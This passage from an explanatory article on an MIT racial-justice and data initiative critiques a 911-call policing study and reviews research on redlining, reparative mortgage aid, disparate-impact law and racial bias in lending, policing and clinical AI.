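The explanation for the positive values of Δ in New Orleans is also less certain than the values themselves. They could mean that police there treated white people more harshly, but the authors considered this unlikely and attributed the values to over-reporting instead. In New York, they explained negative values by police bias, although reports that unfairly targeted white people would also produce them. Under this approach, negative values mean police bias against minorities and positive values mean public bias against them, so no result could have led the authors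 to conclude that white people were the victims. Their judgement may be right, but it isn't based on the data. A more direct test would compare how often officers find that calls about Black and white people were unfounded.

The most serious problem is that the call records do not give the race of people police did not stop, so the authors had to infer it. For each type of call in a precinct, they found the matching types of stop, calculated the racial mix of the people stopped after calls, and assumed that the people reported in that type of call had the same mix.

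If each type of call matches one type of stop, this method always gives Black and white people the same stop rate for that type. Suppose there are N calls and S stops of one type, and a share b of the people stopped are Black. The method assigns bN of the calls to Black people, and bS of the stops involve Black people, so their stop rate is bS/bN, or S/N. The white rate is also S/N. The method therefore hides any police bias in stopping people within that type, and makes Black people seem to be the subject of more calls instead.

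The method can even reverse the sign of Δ. If the 400 assailants and jaywalkers from the earlier example all came to police attention through one type of 911 call, Δ is −0.05, because the true rates of force are 25 percent for white people and 30 percent for Black people. But two thirds of those stopped are Black, so the method assigns about 267 calls to Black people and 133 to white people. The estimated rates become 22.5 percent for Black people (60 ÷ 267) and 37.5 percent for white people (50 ÷ 133), so Δ becomes +0.15 and police discrimination in stops is mistaken for over-reporting by the public.

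The New Orleans result may not have arisen this way, because real call and stop types do not always match one to one, and Δ also depends on which types of call involve each group. But the result could come from police bias, the explanation the authors were trying to separate from over-reporting. This problem matters less for the New York and Seattle findings. If police there stopped Black people too readily, that would have raised Δ, yet it was still mostly negative.

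Han and colleagues acknowledge that their inference is imperfect, because call-takers may respond differently when a caller mentions a suspect's race. They propose collecting recordings and transcripts of 911 calls to find out the race of the people reported. The published confidence intervals are too narrow, because they were calculated as if the inferred numbers came from records. Han and colleagues also warn that their data cover particular years and that any reform should use the latest figures.

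Hoekstra and Sloan (2022), in *Does Race Matter for Police Use of Force?*, studied 1.6 million 911 calls in two cities where dispatchers had no discretion over which officer to send. White and Black officers should therefore have received similar calls, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in their use of force to the officers. This design cannot measure bias among callers, which the MIT study was meant to measure.

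The MIT study appears to have drawn no published critique, and its authors appear to have published no follow-up in 2025 or 2026. Other researchers have kept working on the missing encounters. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024), for example, argues for using mobility data, which record people's movements.

### When the AI is not accurate

The paper's AI setting requires a system that rarely reports innocent people. The paper gives gunshot detectors and facial recognition as examples but says it does not advocate either. Facial recognition errors can lead to wrongful arrests, as when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a false match.

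Gunshot detection has a similar problem. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Julie Lee, which reported that nearly 70 percent of alerts in Boston from one system, ShotSpotter, led to dead ends. Some of those alerts may have been correct, with the gunman gone before officers arrived. But even a correct alert identifies only a place, so officers may stop innocent people nearby. In that case ξ is not close to 0, and the analysis for 911 calls applies instead. A disparity could then come from the detector, where the city installed it, or the officers who responded.

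### The Data Hub and predictive policing

The initiative has since made more policing data available through its public Data Hub, which in November 2024 held 911 dispatch and police stop data from 40 of the largest American cities, according to Murray. Ben Lewis, then a recent MIT master's graduate, built the hub to let researchers get the data through a website or the programming language Python. He hoped to add more cities, as well as sentencing records that would allow researchers to follow cases beyond the police. Data from 40 cities could show whether New Orleans is unusual, but researchers would still have to infer race if the other cities' call records leave out the same information.

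Another of the initiative's projects examines hotspot predictive policing, which uses past data to choose small areas for extra patrols. The Markup (2021) traces the practice to the 1990s, when cities such as New York used crime and arrest records to find "hot spots". Researchers at the time found that this reduced crime without necessarily moving it elsewhere, but critics, including a federal judge, objected to tactics such as stop-and-frisk. Software such as PredPol later began to forecast where crimes would happen.

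According to MIT IDSS, these systems rely on narrow data and objectives, which lead to disproportionate policing of small areas. Its researchers are studying how this policing affects communities, apart from any change in crime, but do not appear to have published results. A related project uses data from more than 2,000 police departments to measure how technologies such as drones, body-worn cameras and predictive policing affect racial bias.

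The 911 study suggests checking for caller bias in any program that learns from calls instead of arrests. Such a program avoids repeating the pattern of past arrests, but it will pick up any such bias. In the earlier example, the public reported 1,500 Black people and 1,000 white people, although each group included 600 offenders. If the two groups lived in separate neighbourhoods, a program that counted calls would rate the Black neighbourhood as having 50 percent more crime.

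## Lending, housing and health care

Watkins joined the initiative's housing team because he sees discrimination in housing as a major cause of the racial wealth gap. A house is the largest asset of most American homeowners. They gain when prices rise, and they can leave the house to their children, who may then be able to afford a down payment. A family that could not get a mortgage in 1950 missed these gains, and its grandchildren may still have less savings when they apply for loans.

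MIT IDSS specifies one contribution by Watkins to the housing work, a panel he hosted at the initiative's April 2022 symposium, *Beyond Fairness: Big Data, Racial Justice & Housing*. Others in the initiative have worked with tenants. In 2024, for example, MIT IDSS reported that graduate student Nolen Scruggs was working with a local tenant association on housing inequality.

*Beyond Fairness* (So, Lohia and colleagues, 2022), the most detailed study of housing from this circle, appeared two months after the symposium. Wonyoung So and Catherine D'Ignazio worked in MIT's urban studies department and A. E. Hosoi at IDSS, while their two co-authors worked for Microsoft and IBM in India. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab funded the paper. Watkins was not an author, and the paper mentions neither him nor the initiative. It is connected to the initiative through Hosoi's institute and the shared theme.

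### Redlining and the value of a home

In the late 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded the lending risk of city neighbourhoods from A ("best") to D ("hazardous"). It typically gave a D to neighbourhoods where Black people and immigrants lived. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) refused to insure mortgages in such areas, a practice now called redlining. Congress banned housing discrimination in 1968, and the FHA then began to insure Black buyers' mortgages, but mostly in segregated neighbourhoods and on worse terms. Lenders later targeted the same areas with high-interest subprime loans, and many owners lost their homes in the foreclosure crisis of the late 2000s.

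In the first of two studies, So and colleagues tested whether D-graded neighbourhoods fared worse than similar ones with better grades. They compared each with up to 100 such neighbourhoods within 15 kilometres, using census data from 1940 to 2016. To make the comparison fair, they matched or weighted neighbourhoods by population, density, share of white residents, segregation, rent and building age in 1940.

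Homes in the D neighbourhoods were worth less throughout the period. In the 1940s the estimated ten-year return on a home was 16 to 20 percentage points lower there. The gap in returns closed after 1968 and reversed for a time, but by 2016 it was about as wide as it had been before the ban. Non-white home ownership after 1968 was about ten percentage points higher in the D neighbourhoods, so many non-white families who were finally able to buy did so where houses were worth less.

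The grade itself may not have caused all of this. The agency that drew the maps refinanced many Black borrowers' mortgages, while a different agency, the FHA, kept discriminatory insurance rules. So and colleagues therefore treat the maps as a record of how officials and the property industry saw each neighbourhood. They did not match on residents' incomes, so the D neighbourhoods may have been poorer to begin with. They acknowledge that unmeasured differences could affect the results and present the study as one piece of evidence among many.

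### The cost of reversing a refusal

In the second study, which is about current mortgages, So and colleagues modelled existing lending to estimate how much aid Black applicants would need to get a prime loan, which they defined as one with an interest rate less than 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark. They did not propose a new way to decide who gets a loan, although the paper's title refers to "reparative algorithms".

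They used 2020 records that American lenders must file by law, covering about 3.1 million applications for conventional mortgages and 826,000 for FHA-backed ones. The method has four steps:

1. Train a statistical model to predict which applicants got a prime loan, leaving out their race and sex.
2. Choose the inputs that aid could change. These were the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value) and the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of monthly income).
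3. For each Black applicant whom the model refuses, search for a cut in one of these ratios that would reverse the decision.
4. Convert the cut into dollars. If someone wants to borrow $85,000 for a $100,000 home, lowering the loan-to-value ratio from 85 to 80 percent costs $5,000.

| | Conventional loans | FHA-backed loans |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants refused a prime loan by the model | 41,830 | 52,973 |
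| Refusals that aid could reverse | 39,028 | 45,055 |
| Total down-payment aid | $891 million | None |
| Average down-payment aid | $41,256 | None |
| Total debt aid per month | $3.6 million | $26 million |
| Average debt aid per month | $205 | $578 |

The paper describes the average refused applicant for a conventional loan as needing both $41,256 toward a down payment and $205 a month toward debt. But dividing the total for each kind of help by its average gives about 21,600 people who needed help with the down payment and 17,600 who needed help with debt. These add up to roughly the number of applicants whose refusals aid could reverse, so most apparently needed only one kind of help. Down-payment aid reversed no FHA refusals, which the paper attributes to the FHA's low minimum down payment of 3.5 percent.

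So and colleagues then used the model to assess a real programme. Evanston, a suburb of Chicago, offers $25,000 for housing to Black people who lived there between 1919 and 1968, or whose ancestors did. The researchers used figures for Cook County, which includes Evanston. For applicants for conventional loans, putting the $25,000 towards a down payment would reverse only 500 of 1,843 refusals. For applicants for FHA-backed loans, spending it on two years of debt payments would reverse 1,513 of 2,266. This is useful to a city because it shows that the same grant could help far more people in one form than in another.

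The second figure is less certain, though. A larger down payment permanently shrinks the mortgage, but two years of help with a car loan may leave most of that loan unpaid, so a lender might reasonably ignore the help when deciding on a 30-year mortgage. To address this problem, So and colleagues suggest that cities work out with local lenders how to count the aid.

### How far to trust the estimate

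The mortgage records do not include credit scores, which are among the most important factors in a lender's decision. The paper also does not report how often the model's predictions matched what lenders did. The 41,830 refusals amount to about 31 percent of the Black applicants for conventional loans. Among applicants of all races, at most about 8 percent were turned down or got a subprime loan. Black applicants do get worse results on average, but a difference this large suggests that the model may also have refused many people who actually got prime loans. If so, the estimated cost is too high.

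In another respect the figure is too low, because it covers only people who applied for a mortgage. Many others may never have applied because they expected a refusal, and a national aid programme would encourage some of them to apply. This is why So and colleagues call the figure a minimum.

Another problem is that the model excludes each applicant's race but includes the minority share of the neighbourhood's population, which can act as a proxy for race. If lenders treated otherwise identical applicants worse in minority neighbourhoods, the model could learn to do the same. The estimated aid would then include money to offset discrimination that is already illegal, when it would be better to stop the lender from discriminating.

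### Who may receive reparative aid

Giving aid by race raises a legal problem that the estimate does not account for. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) argue that American law best supports race-aware algorithms when they correct measurable discrimination traceable to the institution using them. They accept that many past wrongs would go unremedied because nobody can trace responsibility that precisely. Evanston's programme comes closer to this standard than a national one for all Black applicants, since it ties payments to one city and to a period when discrimination was common there.

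There is also a moral dispute among philosophers about what reparations are, as Zhang (2023) points out in *Redress and worldmaking*. If reparations are compensation for a past loss, it matters whether an applicant's family suffered that loss, but if they are meant to build a fairer society, the applicant's present lack of wealth may matter more. The mortgage model cannot settle this dispute because it calculates only what it would cost to reverse a refusal.

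So and D'Ignazio (2023) later compared kinds of special purpose credit programs, which lenders design for groups that have trouble getting credit, in *Race-neutral vs race-conscious*. They predicted that national programs that select people by race would be two to three times more effective than the other existing kinds at closing the racial gap in housing wealth. This prediction comes from a model, not a trial, but it shows how much less effective programs might be if they selected people on some other basis.

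### Biased models and better alternatives

Newer lending software can also treat applicants differently because of their race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on real loan applications with the race and credit score changed at random. The models recommended rejecting Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical white applicants. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. Those models are now old, and the instruction would not change applicants' unequal savings.

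Lenders can do more by comparing several models, as the invented lender could have compared its savings and rent rules. Researchers call a model that performs about as well as the others but has a smaller racial gap a less discriminatory algorithm. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses American mortgage data to test a method of choosing between models. The method is meant to be simple enough for public agencies and for companies without specialist staff.

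Landlords use similar software to screen tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, was refused a flat after a company called SafeRent gave her a low score, although she had a government voucher that would have paid much of the rent. She and others sued, arguing that the scores disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic voucher holders. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, warned in a report for legislators, *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap* (2026), that AI will probably widen the wealth gap unless governments require safeguards in housing, lending and employment.

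### The retreat from disparate-impact law

Louis's case relied partly on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. A company can usually defend such a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. The doctrine therefore gives lenders a reason to look for less discriminatory algorithms.

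In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" for mortgages and other credit from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule also bars lenders from using race to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit program. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, describes the changes to these programs as applying to for-profit lenders. The restriction on using race rules out much of what So and D'Ignazio had found most effective.

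The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Fair-housing groups and two firms had sued in May but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments will continue until January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the bureau may win, because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a second lawsuit in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for an organisation that represents them.

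Housing law has changed less. The federal housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to remove its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act and leave disparate-impact questions to the courts. In August it proposed a similar change for organisations that receive its funding. It does not appear to have finalised either proposal. Even if it does, tenants could still bring cases like Louis's, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. States can also enforce their own laws. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

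HUD argues that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to use race, because they must examine their results by race and may then change their decisions to even out those results. Supporters of the liability can reply that a lender that replaces a rule about savings with one about rent still applies the same rule to everyone. The central disagreement is over whether choosing a rule partly for its racial effects counts as treating people differently by race.

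### Watkins's mental-health tool

Watkins's main health project during his year at MIT was separate from the initiative's health care team. He told MIT News that he was helping to build a platform that would collect data on people's activities and behaviour in real time. It would look for patterns in when and where certain mental states emerged, and pass them to the people providing care. The aim was to make limited services go further. Demand for mental health care in the United States far exceeds supply, and people of colour have more difficulty getting care.

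For example, the platform might detect that a patient's anxiety rises after night shifts, which the patient may not have noticed or may forget to mention at an appointment. The same record could seriously harm the patient if it reached an employer or an insurer, so Watkins wanted users to control what their care provider saw and wanted nobody else to have access.

If a patient uses this control to hide the worst days, the provider may wrongly conclude that the patient is improving. But without it, people who fear exposure may refuse to use the tool at all, so a partial record is probably better than none. The platform was still in development in March 2022, and MIT News reported no trial or results.

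### Race in clinical AI

Watkins's colleagues wrote the published health research associated with the initiative. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who leads the health care team, gave a talk on fair organ allocation in March 2022, according to MIT IDSS. Later that year, she and Fotini Christia co-wrote *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), which reports an experiment on how people respond to biased advice. The participants, 438 clinicians and 516 other people, chose whether to send medical help or the police in response to descriptions of mental health emergencies.

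Without AI advice, the participants' decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose to call the police more often for Black and Muslim men. But when the system only flagged a risk of violence, their choices remained unbiased. So a hospital may be able to limit the harm from a biased model by changing how it presents the model's output, even before the model is fixed. The emergencies were fictional, however, and clinicians under pressure may behave differently.

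Ghassemi has also studied whether models that can detect a patient's race in a medical image use it in their diagnoses, a question left open by the experiment that Watkins described on Unlocking Us. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined models for radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, using data that included six collections of chest X-rays. They found that the models used demographic information as a shortcut. If a disease is more common in one group in the training data, for instance, a model can partly predict the diagnosis from signs of group membership and will then be wrong more often about patients who do not fit the pattern.

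The researchers could correct these gaps for patients like those in the training data, but the corrections often failed on data from other hospitals. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to stay fairer in new settings. A hospital therefore needs to test a model's fairness on its own patients instead of relying on the developer's test, and this requires recording patients' race.

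Language models have shown similar problems when assessing written cases. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), a study from outside the MIT initiative, tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details, one with no social description and the others with labels such as "Black", "homeless" or "high-income". Across more than 1.7 million answers, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients with certain labels, including Black patients. They recommended advanced scans such as MRI more often for patients labelled high-income.

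Since only the labels changed, these differences are bias and not merely disparities. Some do not involve withheld care, so a test that looks only for undertreatment would miss them. Developers have since replaced the models in the study, so its figures may not apply to the ones hospitals use now.
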